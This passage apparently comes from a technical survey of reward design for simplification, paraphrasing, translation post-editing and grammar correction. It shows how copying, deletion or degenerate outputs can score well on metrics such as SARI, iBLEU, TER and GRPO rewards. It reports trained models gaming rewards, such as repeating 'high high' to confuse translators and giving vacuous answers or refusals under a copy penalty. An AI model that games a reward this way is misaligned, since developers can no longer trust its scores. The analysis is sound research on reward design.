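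A shortened copy avoids both penalties because it isn't an exact copy and the length penalty covers only outputs that are too long. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues do not report how often their model copied or how much it cut, so some of the gain in SARI could come from deletion alone. They used SARI only because Catalan had no metric that works without references, and they recommend such metrics for future training.

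Other recent work has dropped the reference. *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition* (2025) trains on complex sentences alone. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which targets learners of Russian, describes an earlier reward that penalizes the gap between the difficulty a reader needs and the output's difficulty as predicted by a separate model. This reward penalizes copying an advanced text for a beginner, but a copy still scores well if the input was already at the right level.

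*Right at My Level* (2026) uses GRPO with rewards for vocabulary, meaning and coherence. The vocabulary reward is the share of content words at or below the reader's level, minus the same share for the original text, so a copy earns zero. The subtraction cancels under GRPO, as it did for the copy's overlap score, but an output with easier words still ranks above the copy on this reward without matching a reference's wording.

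Deleting hard words also raises this vocabulary reward. If 7 of a sentence's 10 content words are easy enough, replacing one hard word with an easy one raises the share of easy words from 0.70 to 0.80, while deleting the hard word raises it to 0.78. The vocabulary reward alone only slightly favors replacement over deletion, so the reward for meaning, which tests whether one text follows from the other, has to prevent lost content.

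## Paraphrasing: subtracting similarity to the input

A copy of the input is never a correct paraphrase, though it is sometimes the right output in grammar correction and simplification. A flat penalty on similarity to the source is therefore easier to defend in paraphrasing than in grammar correction, where it would penalize some correct outputs.

### Copying against trained systems

Mao and Lee (*Polly Want a Cracker*, 2019) scored unchanged inputs on three datasets and compared the scores with the best published results. The Twitter dataset pairs tweets that link to the same page, Quora pairs questions marked as duplicates, and MSCOCO pairs captions that different people wrote for the same image.

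| Dataset | BLEU of a copy | Best published BLEU | METEOR of a copy | Best published METEOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter | 65.26 | 45.74 | 41.73 | 20.18 |
| Quora | 41.59 | 43.54 | 38.60 | 33.6 |
| MSCOCO | 19.0 | 44.0 | 23.9 | 34.7 |

The earlier papers did not specify their test sentences, so Mao and Lee used the full Twitter and Quora datasets, then repeated the comparison on random samples. In 250 Twitter samples, the copies never scored below 74.01 BLEU. In 1,200 Quora samples, they never scored above 43.12, just below the best published system's score.

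Copying scores low on MSCOCO partly because many of the references aren't paraphrases of the input, which makes the low score less reassuring. Two people who describe the same picture often mention different things, and human raters gave these pairs only 3.38 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.82 for Quora.

Mao and Lee also cut words from the start of each input. On Twitter, the remaining text still beat the best published BLEU score after they cut 42% of the input, and the best METEOR score after they cut 56%.

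### iBLEU and its break-even point

The usual remedy is iBLEU, which Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, introduced. It subtracts self-BLEU, the BLEU score between the output and the source:

$$\text{iBLEU} = \alpha \cdot \text{BLEU}(\text{output}, \text{reference}) - (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{BLEU}(\text{output}, \text{source}).$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value penalizes copying more. SARI rewards words the output was right to keep, but iBLEU's second term penalizes everything shared with the source, including names and numbers. The penalty doesn't cancel under GRPO, because self-BLEU differs from one output to the next. A developer can compute iBLEU from two ordinary BLEU scores if the grader has access to the source.

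A copy has a self-BLEU of 100. Write $B_c$ for its BLEU score against the reference, and $B_p$ and $S_p$ for the BLEU and self-BLEU of a paraphrase. The copy wins when $\alpha B_c - 100(1-\alpha)$ exceeds $\alpha B_p - (1-\alpha)S_p$, which rearranges to

$$B_c - B_p > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(100 - S_p).$$

The right-hand side is the number of BLEU points by which a paraphrase can trail the copy before copying becomes the better strategy.

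| α | Self-BLEU 10 | Self-BLEU 30 | Self-BLEU 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 38.6 | 30.0 | 17.1 |

At α = 0.9, a paraphrase that shares nothing with the source can trail a copy of the input by at most 11.1 BLEU points before it scores lower on iBLEU. The best published Twitter system trailed the copy by 19.5 points, so copying would have beaten it on iBLEU whatever its self-BLEU was.

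A reward has to score single sentences, where the problem is worse. Suppose the source is "the shop on the corner closes at six every evening ." and the only reference replaces "closes" with "shuts". The scores below are BLEU without smoothing, from 0 to 1.

| Output | BLEU | Self-BLEU | iBLEU, α = 0.9 | iBLEU, α = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "shuts" for "closes" | 1.000 | 0.702 | 0.830 | 0.489 |
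| "opens" for "closes" | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.561 | 0.281 |
| Copy | 0.702 | 1.000 | 0.532 | 0.191 |
| "store" for "shop" | 0.483 | 0.807 | 0.354 | 0.096 |
| "every evening the corner shop closes at six ." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these outputs are good paraphrases, but two of them score below the copy. The output that says the opposite of the source scores above the copy. If the five outputs formed a GRPO group at α = 0.9, training would make the copy and the output with the opposite meaning more likely, and the "store" output and the full rewrite less likely.

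Lowering α helps only slowly. The full rewrite outscores the copy once α falls below 0.59, and "store" does so only below 0.47. However, an output that shares no four-word run with either text scores zero, so random words would tie with the full rewrite and, below 0.59, also beat the copy.

Sun and Zhou paraphrased English sentences by translating them into Chinese and back, and tuned the two translation systems together to raise the iBLEU score. Two annotators then judged 100 sentences at each setting, which gives 200 judgments per row.

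| α | BLEU | Self-BLEU | Same meaning | Different sentence form | Unusable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 30.75 | 53.51 | 114 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 28.28 | 48.08 | 92 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 27.39 | 35.64 | 91 | 57 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 23.27 | 26.30 | 60 | 83 | 35 |

The penalty reduced copying, but at α = 0.7 the annotators found the meaning fully preserved about half as often as with no penalty. Below 0.6, the sentences became incomprehensible. Sun and Zhou recommend values between 0.7 and 0.9. Their systems could only adjust a small set of weights and choose among existing translations, so a language model trained on the same score has more freedom to exploit it.

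### How the choice of α changes the ranking

*Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing* (Hosking and Lapata, 2021) used α = 0.7 to evaluate the question paraphraser Separator. A copy of the input scored −4.03 on Paralex, a set of questions from WikiAnswers, and −7.17 on Quora, the lowest score on both datasets. Separator scored highest, with 14.84 on Paralex and 5.84 on Quora.

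Hosking and Lapata also give the BLEU and self-BLEU scores, so readers can recalculate iBLEU with a different weight α. On Quora, the copy overtakes Separator once α exceeds about 0.83. At 0.9, the copy leads all ten entries with 19.3, and Separator drops from first place to eighth with 11.7. On Paralex, Separator still beats the copy at 0.9, by 29.2 to 23.4, because its BLEU score there is almost as high as the copy's.

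Their human evaluation supports the lower weight. Crowdworkers compared Separator with three other systems and found that it varied the wording most and preserved the meaning better than all but one, which barely changed its input. Still, 0.7 has a weakness on Quora. An output with no overlap would score 0, which is higher than the copy's score and almost the same as the 0.04 scored by ParaNMT, a real paraphrasing system.

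Stronger models can do worse than weaker ones when compared with a copy of the input. *SMCLM* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and Poświata, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on three datasets, using a BLEU that counts runs of up to three words. On Quora, GPT-4o-mini scored 8.2 against the references, while a copy scored 36.5. The BLEU scores and the model's overlap with its input imply that a copy gets a higher iBLEU when α is above about 0.71 on Quora, 0.80 on MSCOCO and 0.89 on a set of news sentences. These thresholds are approximate because the overlap is averaged over five outputs, while the BLEU score covers only the best one. At α = 0.9, an unchanged input would therefore earn a higher average reward than GPT-4o-mini's paraphrase on all three datasets.

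### A probable error in one comparison

Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) report in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* that copying the input beat every system they tested on Quora by BLEU, ROUGE and iBLEU. Their own model uses a blocking rule to avoid copying as it generates text. When the model produces a word from the source, the rule can forbid the word that follows it in the source, but only for the next step. People preferred this model to a supervised Transformer in 41% of comparisons and preferred the Transformer in 31%. They also preferred it to CorruptLM, another model trained without paraphrase pairs. However, it had the lowest BLEU score of the three.

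The iBLEU column looks wrong, however. Every value in it equals 0.9 times the BLEU score minus 3.04, to within rounding.

| Output | BLEU | Published iBLEU | 0.9 × BLEU − 3.04 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | 30.4 | 24.3 | 24.32 |
| Supervised Transformer | 22.3 | 17.0 | 17.03 |
| Niu and colleagues' model, no blocking in the final output | 20.7 | 15.6 | 15.59 |
| CorruptLM | 16.8 | 12.1 | 12.08 |
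| Niu and colleagues' final model | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.65 |

With α = 0.9, the calculation should subtract a tenth of each system's self-BLEU, so the amount should vary between systems and be 10 for the copy. Most likely, the calculation instead used the BLEU score between source and reference, which is fixed at 30.4, and so subtracted 3.04 for every system. In the paper's appendix, the subtracted amount ranges from about 0.8 to 4.9 for systems whose scores come from other papers, as expected from a correct calculation.

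This is an inference from the published numbers. With a self-BLEU of 100, the copy would score about 17.4. It would still beat the final model, which people preferred, because that model could not exceed 12.7 even with a self-BLEU of zero. The copy would narrowly lose its overall lead to the best supervised system in the appendix, which has 18.0.

### What BERT-iBLEU rewards

Niu and colleagues proposed a metric that drops the reference. BERT-iBLEU combines self-BLEU with BERTScore, which uses the language model BERT to turn the words of two texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. With *B* for the BERTScore between source and output and *S* for self-BLEU, both between 0 and 1, the formula is

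$$\text{BERT-iBLEU} = \frac{\beta + 1}{\dfrac{\beta}{B} + \dfrac{1}{1 - S}}, \qquad \beta = 4.$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. A copy has *B* = 1 and *S* = 1, so its score is zero.

When two annotators chose the same winner from a pair of outputs, BERT-iBLEU agreed with them 68.9% of the time, compared with 45.3% for BLEU and 39.4% for iBLEU. The suspected error probably doesn't affect this test, because subtracting a fixed source-reference score would have made iBLEU rank the outputs exactly as BLEU did. The test favored BERT-iBLEU in two ways. Every pair included a paraphrase by Niu and colleagues' own model, whose training examples they had selected with BERT-iBLEU, and they had told the annotators that copying is not paraphrasing.

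Without a reference, a valid synonym no longer loses points for differing from the annotator's choice. But the metric now depends on BERTScore to detect a change of meaning, because self-BLEU is the same for "shuts" and "opens" in the shop example. Niu and colleagues list failures of this kind in their model's output, such as "lose weight" for "gain weight", and "How will you tell if someone loves you?" for a question about knowing that you love someone.

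The formula also favors large changes over small ones. The correct paraphrase with "shuts" can score at most 0.68 because it shares much of its wording with the source. An output with a self-BLEU of zero scores higher if its BERTScore is above 0.63, which is a low threshold. In Perełkiewicz and colleagues' tests on news sentences, an older system called CGMH had a BERTScore of 0.81 against its inputs, although its fluency score was only 0.46 and its similarity score from a model that compares whole sentences was 0.49.

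The same tests show how this can distort a comparison. A small fine-tuned GPT-2 beat GPT-4o-mini on BERT-iBLEU in all three datasets, scoring 87.7 against 86.2 on Quora. On Quora, its paraphrases shared much less wording with the source, but they were less fluent (87 against 97) and less similar in meaning by the whole-sentence measure (75.5 against 83.4). When Perełkiewicz and colleagues replaced BERTScore with the whole-sentence measure in BERT-iBLEU, GPT-4o-mini scored higher on two of the three datasets.

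*On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit from the self-BLEU term in its own tests. On paraphrases of tweets, BERT-iBLEU had a correlation of 0.488 with human scores, compared with 0.491 for plain BERTScore, also computed against the input. The result on Chinese bank questions was similar. These datasets contained few near-copies, so a penalty for copying had little effect.

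Their more useful finding for reward design is that people want a paraphrase to differ noticeably from the source, but don't keep scoring it higher for differing more. They compared pairs of paraphrases that were about equally close to the source in meaning but differed in edit distance, measured from 0 to 1. When at least one paraphrase in the pair was within 0.35 of the source, human scores rose with the distance, with a correlation of about 0.64. When both were farther away, the correlation was 0.02.

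Shen and colleagues built this into a metric called ParaScore, which adds a novelty term to BERTScore. With *d* for the edit distance, the term is

$$D = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1.35}{0.35}\,d - 1 & \text{if } d \le 0.35 \\[4pt] 0.35 & \text{if } d > 0.35. \end{cases}$$

A copy gets −1, and every output beyond the threshold gets the same 0.35, so a model gains nothing by drifting further from the input. When the researchers added unchanged inputs to the tweets and gave these copies a human score of zero, ParaScore's correlation was 0.527 with the threshold and 0.358 without it. They acknowledge that adding exact copies is an artificial test. BERT-iBLEU's correlation oddly fell to 0.327, even though its formula also scores these copies zero. The researchers' implementation may differ from the published formula.

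### Training paraphrasers

Recent training methods often use no references. An early example, *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), combined rewards for similar meaning, fluency and words not in the input. It set strict limits on each so that a copy's perfect similarity could not make up for its lack of new words.

In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite English so that translation systems handle it worse, the reverse of Lyu and colleagues' goal. Their first reward for preserving meaning kept rising as the output's similarity to the input approached 1. The model responded with minimal edits, and training collapsed earlier. They replaced this reward with one that gives an output +0.5 if its similarity is at least 0.70 and −0.5 otherwise. A copy then earns no more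 for similarity than a bolder paraphrase that meets the threshold. They give no figures for this change, but it fits Shen and colleagues' finding. Outputs need enough similarity and enough novelty, and rewarding more of either encourages the model to overdo it.

The threshold did not prevent every shortcut. After 3,500 training steps, the word pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times in the model's rewrites, apparently because it reliably confused the translators. The researchers used a version from step 2,000 instead.

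In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rephrase factual questions. Another language model checks whether each paraphrase keeps the meaning, and those that fail get a reward of zero. Those that pass also earn a diversity reward, which ranks them by how much they differ from the other paraphrases in the same GRPO group. Self-BLEU here compares outputs with one another, not with the source. A copy of the source question passes the meaning check, and it could rank as the most diverse if the other paraphrases resemble one another.

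The second stage of training closes this gap. It uses questions that a question-answering model gets right and rewards a paraphrase only if it makes that model answer wrongly. A copy should produce the same right answer and earn nothing. In the first stage, the share of paraphrases that preserved the meaning rose from 65% to 80%, while average diversity fell from 0.90 to 0.86. After the second stage, 87% preserved the meaning and average diversity was 0.93. Without either stage of training, Qwen3-4B preserved the meaning 98% of the time but had a diversity of only 0.40, and Yu and colleagues describe its paraphrases as conservative or nearly copied.

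*Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) uses direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. The preferred output is the paraphrase whose numerical representation is farthest from those of the others. A copy is unlikely to be chosen if the alternatives vary, but a paraphrase that has changed the meaning may well be the farthest away.

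A penalty for copying can also make a model say very little. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes this in question answering, where a model was rewarded for answers that its source documents supported. GRPO training on that reward raised the copied share of Qwen3.5-9B's answers from 38.8% to 72.8%. Adding a copy penalty cut that share to 11.8% but raised the share of vacuous text from 18.1% to 67.4%, and the model refused to answer 64.5% of the time. The share of correct answers fell to 20.2%, less than half its level before training.

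## Machine translation post-editing: the do-nothing baseline

Machine translations often score better unedited than after an automatic post-editor has tried to correct them. *INDICQE-APE* (Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems with the unedited drafts on translations from English into four Indian languages. Hindi was the only language for which any system beat the drafts. For Marathi, Tamil and Malayalam, the drafts scored better than all three systems on all four overlap metrics in the comparison.

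The unedited draft scores well partly because a person made each reference by editing that draft. Annotators make most grammar-correction references in a similar way, but a post-editing system, unlike a grammar corrector, can ignore the draft and translate the original sentence again. An excellent new translation may share few words with the reference.

### A reference made from the draft

Snover and colleagues, who introduced TER, also proposed human-targeted TER (HTER). Someone edits a system's output just enough to make it correct, and HTER counts the edits between the output and the edited version. This avoids penalizing the system for valid wording that another translator would not have chosen.

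Post-editing competitions use the term HTER more loosely. *CUNI System for WMT16 Automatic Post-Editing and Multimodal Translation Tasks* (2016), by one group of entrants, uses it for the TER between a system's output and the manually edited draft. The editors worked on the draft rather than that output, so the reference is human-targeted only for a system that returns the draft unchanged.

Suppose a German sentence has the draft translation "The committee adopted the proposal with a large majority ." and the editor changes "with" to "by". The corrected sentence is the reference. The table gives the TER of three outputs against this reference, and against an edited version of each output.

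| Output | TER against the edited draft | TER against an edit of the output itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the draft | 10% | 10% |
| Draft with "by" for "with" | 0% | 0% |
| "The panel approved the plan by a wide margin ." | 50% | 0% |

The unedited copy of the faulty draft has a BLEU score of 0.66. The new translation needs no correction but scores zero, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

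The same effect complicates comparisons between translation systems. For *LangMark*, a custom-built engine translated English marketing texts into seven languages, and linguists then corrected the output, with instructions to use as much of it as possible. The custom engine had a TER of 31.4% for German against these corrections, while four commercial engines had between 40.4% and 43.2%. *LangMark* presents the gap as a sign of the custom engine's strength in its own field. Some of the gap must come from the references, since the linguists edited that engine's drafts and not the others'.

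### Scores for four Indian languages

Kanojia and colleagues gave two language models, sarvam-m and tiny-aya-fire, the English original and the draft translation, and asked for a corrected translation. The third system, sarvam-translate, is a translation model that received only the original. The table shows each system's character error rate, which is the number of character edits between output and reference divided by the reference's length, and how often the human editor had left the draft untouched.

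| Language | Drafts the editor left untouched | Unedited draft | sarvam-m | tiny-aya-fire | sarvam-translate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 0.5% | 44.5 | 37.6 | 46.7 | 34.4 |
| Marathi | 12.2% | 26.1 | 36.5 | 36.7 | 42.5 |
| Tamil | 29.1% | 43.4 | 54.5 | 57.0 | 63.0 |
| Malayalam | 30.8% | 31.1 | 44.7 | 37.8 | 49.0 |

The drafts win for the same languages on the other three metrics (word-level TER, BLEU and the character-based chrF++). For Malayalam, for instance, the drafts scored 60.9 BLEU and the best system 49.6.

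Kanojia and colleagues attribute the drafts' success to conservative editing, since changing a draft that the editor left alone lowers the score. The Malayalam editors had instructions to make the smallest edit that conveyed the original's meaning. The overall distance between draft and reference can't fully explain the drafts' success, because Tamil and Hindi drafts were about equally far from their references but had opposite results.

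Untouched drafts could account for the entire gap in Tamil and Malayalam, but not in Marathi. The best Marathi system trailed the drafts by 10.4 points. If untouched drafts made up 12.2% of the text, that system would need an error rate of about 85% on them, more than twice its average, to lose that much on them alone. So it must also have made many of the drafts that needed editing less like the editor's version.

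Even where editors often change nothing, a system would beat the unedited drafts if it left alone the drafts that the editor left alone and made even a few of the editor's changes to the others. Kanojia and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that unedited drafts "cannot be beaten" there. None of the three systems was trained on the benchmark's 61,032 training examples, and Kanojia and colleagues expect that a system trained on them would learn to edit conservatively.

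CometKiwi, a neural metric trained on human ratings of translations, gave almost the opposite result. It compares a translation with the original text and uses no reference. It scored the systems above the drafts in 11 of 12 comparisons, although it had scores for only some of the drafts. It also ranked sarvam-translate first in all four languages, whereas the character error rate ranked it last in three. An overlap reward on these references would therefore train a model to avoid outputs that CometKiwi scores highly.

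No human judges compared the outputs with the drafts, so the study does not show which ranking is right. In its separate test of quality metrics, two versions of CometKiwi had average within-language correlations of 0.62 and 0.67 with human ratings. This makes CometKiwi's scores useful but far from decisive evidence, especially since the human ratings covered only the drafts.

### The baseline in competitions

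WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, held its first post-editing competition in 2015. The unedited drafts had a TER of 22.9, and one entrant's corrections raised it to 23.2. Later systems did better. *Learning to Copy for Automatic Post-Editing* (2019) reports that one neural post-editor reduced TER from 24.76 to 22.07 on the 2016 test set, whose drafts came from an older, statistical translation system.

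Neural translation left less to correct. By 2019, the English-German drafts had a TER of 16.84 and a BLEU score of 74.73. *UdS Submission for the WMT 19 Automatic Post-Editing Task* (2019) reports that even a combination of several models raised BLEU by only 0.46, and suggests that few training examples contained real corrections because the drafts were so good.

Post-editors have not always helped, even with weaker drafts. *Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva et al., 2026) reports that no entrant improved on the English-Marathi drafts in 2023. Systems based on large language models did improve neural translations in 2024. In 2025, most of the drafts came from large language models too, and entrants again struggled to improve them, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025).

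### Scoring the gain per edit

WMT (2025) asked entrants to correct drafts with as few changes as possible and scored them without references. The main measure was the change in quality from draft to output according to CometKiwi. A second measure divided this change by the amount of editing. With *Q* for the quality score, it is

$$\text{gain-to-edit ratio} = \frac{Q(\text{output}) - Q(\text{draft})}{\text{TER}(\text{output}, \text{draft})}.$$

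The table gives the averages that Lavie and colleagues report for the six entries over six language pairs. A copy scores zero on the first measure. It has no score on the second because both the gain and the number of edits are zero.

| Entry | Method | Change in quality | Gain-to-edit ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SurreyPAI-S1 | Retranslates, choosing a model by the draft's quality score | +0.020 | +0.016 |
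| Phrase-S1 | Improves fluency, with reasoning steps | +0.003 | +0.006 |
| Pacifico | Explains the errors, then corrects them | −0.006 | −0.033 |
| Phrase-S3 | Corrects only errors | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Phrase-S2 | Improves fluency | −0.010 | −0.024 |
| SurreyPAI-S2 | Blanks out marked errors and fills the gaps | −0.011 | −0.007 |

Four of the six entries made the drafts worse on average, including one told to correct only errors. BLEURT, a learned metric that uses reference translations, also scored all four lower after editing. Those references were translated independently rather than edited from the drafts, so closeness to the draft cannot explain the losses. The entries did best on English-Icelandic, where five of the six improved the drafts, while only the winner did so on English-Japanese. Lavie and colleagues see the same pattern as in earlier years, when weaker drafts left more room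 for improvement.

The ratio gave systems little advantage for making few edits. The winner came first on both measures, yet dividing its gain by its ratio implies a TER of roughly 125% between its output and the draft, which means it made more edits than the draft had words.

The ratio would have a worse problem as a training reward, because after an edit lowers quality, further editing could raise the score by dividing the same loss by a larger number. An output that loses 0.01 scores −0.05 with a TER of 20% but −0.01 with a TER of 100%. In the table, SurreyPAI-S2 lost the most quality but had a better ratio than the three other entries that lost quality, apparently because it changed much more. Subtracting a small penalty for each edit, instead of dividing, would avoid this and give a copy a defined score of zero.

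*Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) avoids the undefined case by computing the ratio only for sentences that the system changed. In one of its tests, the median ratio was +0.0048 but the mean was −0.0019, because a minority of large edits did little good. The mean alone would suggest that the typical edit did harm.

WMT (2026) replaced the correction task with one that asks systems to decide whether a translation is error-free and needs no editing. A translation counts as error-free if human annotators marked no errors in it and gave it a score of at least 85. A post-editor has to make the same decision before it changes anything. In the same year, the organizers stopped using only independent translations as references for their metrics competition. The overview page of WMT (2026) describes references produced by post-editing machine translations or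 by synthetic generation. Where the reference is an edited draft, other translation systems may now be at the same disadvantage as post-editors.

### Hidden improvements or justified restraint?

A strong do-nothing baseline can mean that the metric misses real improvements, or that most drafts need no editing. Human rankings provide the clearest evidence of missed improvements. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, asked three professional translators to rank five Korean translations of each of 886 English segments. Lower average ranks are better.

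| Translation | Average rank |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini post-edit, with the whole document as context | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini post-edit, without it | 2.39 |
| Human post-edit | 2.58 |
| Human reference translation | 3.32 |
| Unedited draft | 4.49 |

(The paper labels the last entry "Human Translation", but its list of the five candidates shows that this must be the draft.) The translators clearly preferred GPT-4o-mini's versions to the draft and ranked them at least as high as the human post-edits. Yet on the full dataset, TER against the human post-edits was 74.8% for the draft and only slightly lower for GPT-4o-mini, at 70.5% without the document and 72.8% with it.

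Such a high TER for the draft suggests that the human editors worked from a different translation. Kim and Kim's results therefore show that overlap scores can barely reflect an improvement that translators find obvious, even when the reference does not favor the draft. The results cannot show how much less of the improvement the scores would reflect if the reference had been made from the draft.

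The case for leaving drafts alone is strongest when they are already good. Four of the six WMT entries in 2025 made the drafts worse according to two learned metrics, and the Tamil and Malayalam editors left about three in ten drafts unchanged. However, it is difficult to decide which drafts to leave alone. In *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026), seven language models checked the same 4,031 German translations after one round of correction, and the share flagged as still containing errors ranged from 5.1% to 31.8% depending on the model.

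In *LangMark*, cautious models tended to score best, even though every language model made fewer edits than the linguists. A model's high score for editing little therefore doesn't prove that human editors also edited little. GPT-4o scored higher than the unedited drafts in six of seven languages on chrF, which measures overlap in character sequences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closer to the linguists' amount of editing but didn't beat the drafts in any language. It also often changed segments that the linguists had left alone, so its low scores partly reflect over-editing.

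Wijesiri and colleagues found a different cause in Sinhala translations of English literature. Their fine-tuned model copied the draft in 71.5% of 200 sampled cases, although human editors had changed every one of those drafts. Only 4% of its outputs matched the human version. As the researchers increased a penalty for departing from the draft, TER kept improving until the model copied everything, which means its edits had made the score worse on average.

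Draft quality does not explain this, because the literary drafts had more to fix (a TER of 25%) than the news drafts (8%), yet the model's edits helped on the news drafts. The literary editors had often made optional changes. GPT-5.2 classified 49.5% of a sample of their edits as purely stylistic, and three Sinhala speakers who checked some of these labels largely agreed. A model can't reliably guess which acceptable phrases an editor will rewrite. Choshen and Abend found the same coverage problem in grammar correction, and here it led to copying under ordinary supervised training, without any reward.

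Learned metrics can detect improvements that overlap scores miss, but they don't always agree with each other. In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, post-editing with the small model Gemma 3 4B raised COMET, a learned metric that uses a reference, by 1.90 points for English-German and 3.32 for English-Chinese. CometKiwi, which uses no reference, fell by 0.23 and 1.78. Lavie and colleagues describe a test set for a recurring fault in reference-free metrics, which often give high scores to translations that start faithful and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. A model trained with CometKiwi as its only reward could learn to exploit this fault.

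The best choice of reward therefore depends on how the post-editing model will be used. If a human will review its output and wants few needless changes, TER against human post-edits is a reasonable reward, provided the editors made few optional changes. If the model may retranslate freely, TER will penalize some of its best translations. A learned quality score is then a better starting point, but people should compare a sample of the outputs with the unedited drafts before trusting any gain in the score.

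## Grammar correction trained by reinforcement learning

*Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, which predates today's large language models, describes one of the first grammar correctors trained directly on GLEU. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme trained a neural network in the ordinary way for 600,000 updates on learners' sentences paired with corrections, then used reinforcement learning for another 600,000. For each sentence, the program sampled 20 outputs, scored each with sentence-level GLEU and subtracted the average from each score. GRPO does the same but also divides by the standard deviation.

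The table gives results on the JFLEG test set of fluency corrections. The human scores come from crowdworkers who ranked different versions of the same sentences.

| Version | GLEU | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited source | 40.54 | −0.760 |
| Ordinary training | 52.75 | −0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.98 | 0.111 |
| Human correction | 62.37 | 1.565 |

Reinforcement learning improved both the GLEU score and the crowdworkers' scores. The final model closed 62% of the gap between the unedited source and the human correction by GLEU, but only 37% by the crowdworkers' scores.

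Copying the input would have earned a high reward on the training data, because annotators had changed only 35% of the sentences in the largest of the three training corpora. The model can't have copied everything, because it scored 13 points higher than the unedited source. But the training may have made it edit somewhat more or less, and Sakaguchi and colleagues did not measure how much it edited.

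### Language models start by editing too much

Older grammar correctors tended to edit too little. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) attributes this to a copying bias in networks that translate faulty sentences into correct ones, and to the fixed list of edits available to systems that tag words. Large language models tend to over-correct instead, replacing acceptable words or polishing the style.

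In grammar correction, precision is the share of a system's edits that match the annotators' edits, and recall is the share of the annotators' edits that the system makes. F0.5 combines the two. Recall divided by precision gives the number of edits the system makes for each annotator edit, though this is approximate when sentences have several references.

*Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites results for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on FCGEC, a set of Chinese sentences by native speakers. The model had a precision of 18.8% and a recall of 36.1%, so it made about 1.9 edits for each edit the annotators made. Some of the extra edits were probably valid.

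Tian, Zhou and Lan (2026) argue in *CSRP* that language models over-correct because they are trained to produce probable text, so they tend to replace wording that is correct but unusual. The choice of training sentences can make this worse. Li and colleagues removed all error-free sentences from the first stage of their supervised training, so at that stage the model never saw an input that it should have returned unchanged. Karpo and Chernodub note that a recent system took the opposite approach and gradually increased the share of unedited sentences during training. That system has the best score on the English BEA-2019 test set of any single fine-tuned model they list.

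Voting can also reduce over-correction without further training. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes a method that samples several corrections and keeps only the edits that enough of them share.

### A separate reward for each case

Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to correct Chinese text. Their reward depends on whether the source has an error and what the model does with it.

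| Source | Output | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Unchanged | 4.0 or 6.0 |
| Correct | Changed | −0.1 |
| Faulty | Matches a reference | 2.1 |
| Faulty | Changed but matches no reference | 0.1 |
| Faulty | Unchanged | −0.05 |

Li and colleagues say they tried 4 and 6 for the first case and chose 6 because it gave a higher F0.5, but their printed equation has 4. The model can also earn up to 0.25 for using the required answer format.

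Under this reward, a model that never edits can still earn a lot. Of the 36,341 sentences in the training set, 54.3% contain errors, so copying every sentence earns 0.457 × 4 − 0.543 × 0.05, or about 1.80 per sentence, while a perfect corrector would earn 2.97. If preserving a correct sentence earns 6 instead of 4, the figures are 2.71 and 3.88.

To see when an edit pays, let *p* be the probability that the sentence has an error, and *s* the probability that an edit to a faulty sentence matches a reference. Editing has the higher expected reward when

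$$p\,(0.1 + 2s) - 0.1\,(1-p) > 4\,(1-p) - 0.05\,p.$$

A model whose edits to faulty sentences succeed half the time should therefore edit only when it is at least 78% sure a sentence has an error. If preserving a correct sentence earns a reward of 6, the threshold rises to 84%. If the reward were 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in Choshen and Abend's condition, the threshold would be 67%.

### A reward for improvement per edit

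Tian and colleagues also trained a Chinese corrector with GRPO, but their reward measures how much closer the output is to the reference than the source was. In the notation of Han and colleagues' reward, which marks edit distances with subscripts for source (s), output (p) and reference (r), they compute

$$\text{RI} = \frac{d_{sr} - d_{pr}}{d_{sr}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{d_{sr} - d_{pr}}{d_{sp}}.$$

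The relative improvement, RI, is the share of the distance to the reference that the model has closed, and η is the improvement per edit. For a faulty source, the rewards are:

- 10 if RI is above 0.99, which in practice means an exact match
- 2 + 5 × RI × η for a smaller improvement
- −3 if there is no improvement
- −2 if the output is empty

If the source is already correct, an unchanged output gets a reward of 2 and any edit gets −2. The paper gives these values only in its text, and its printed formula would instead give −3 for correctly leaving such a sentence unchanged.

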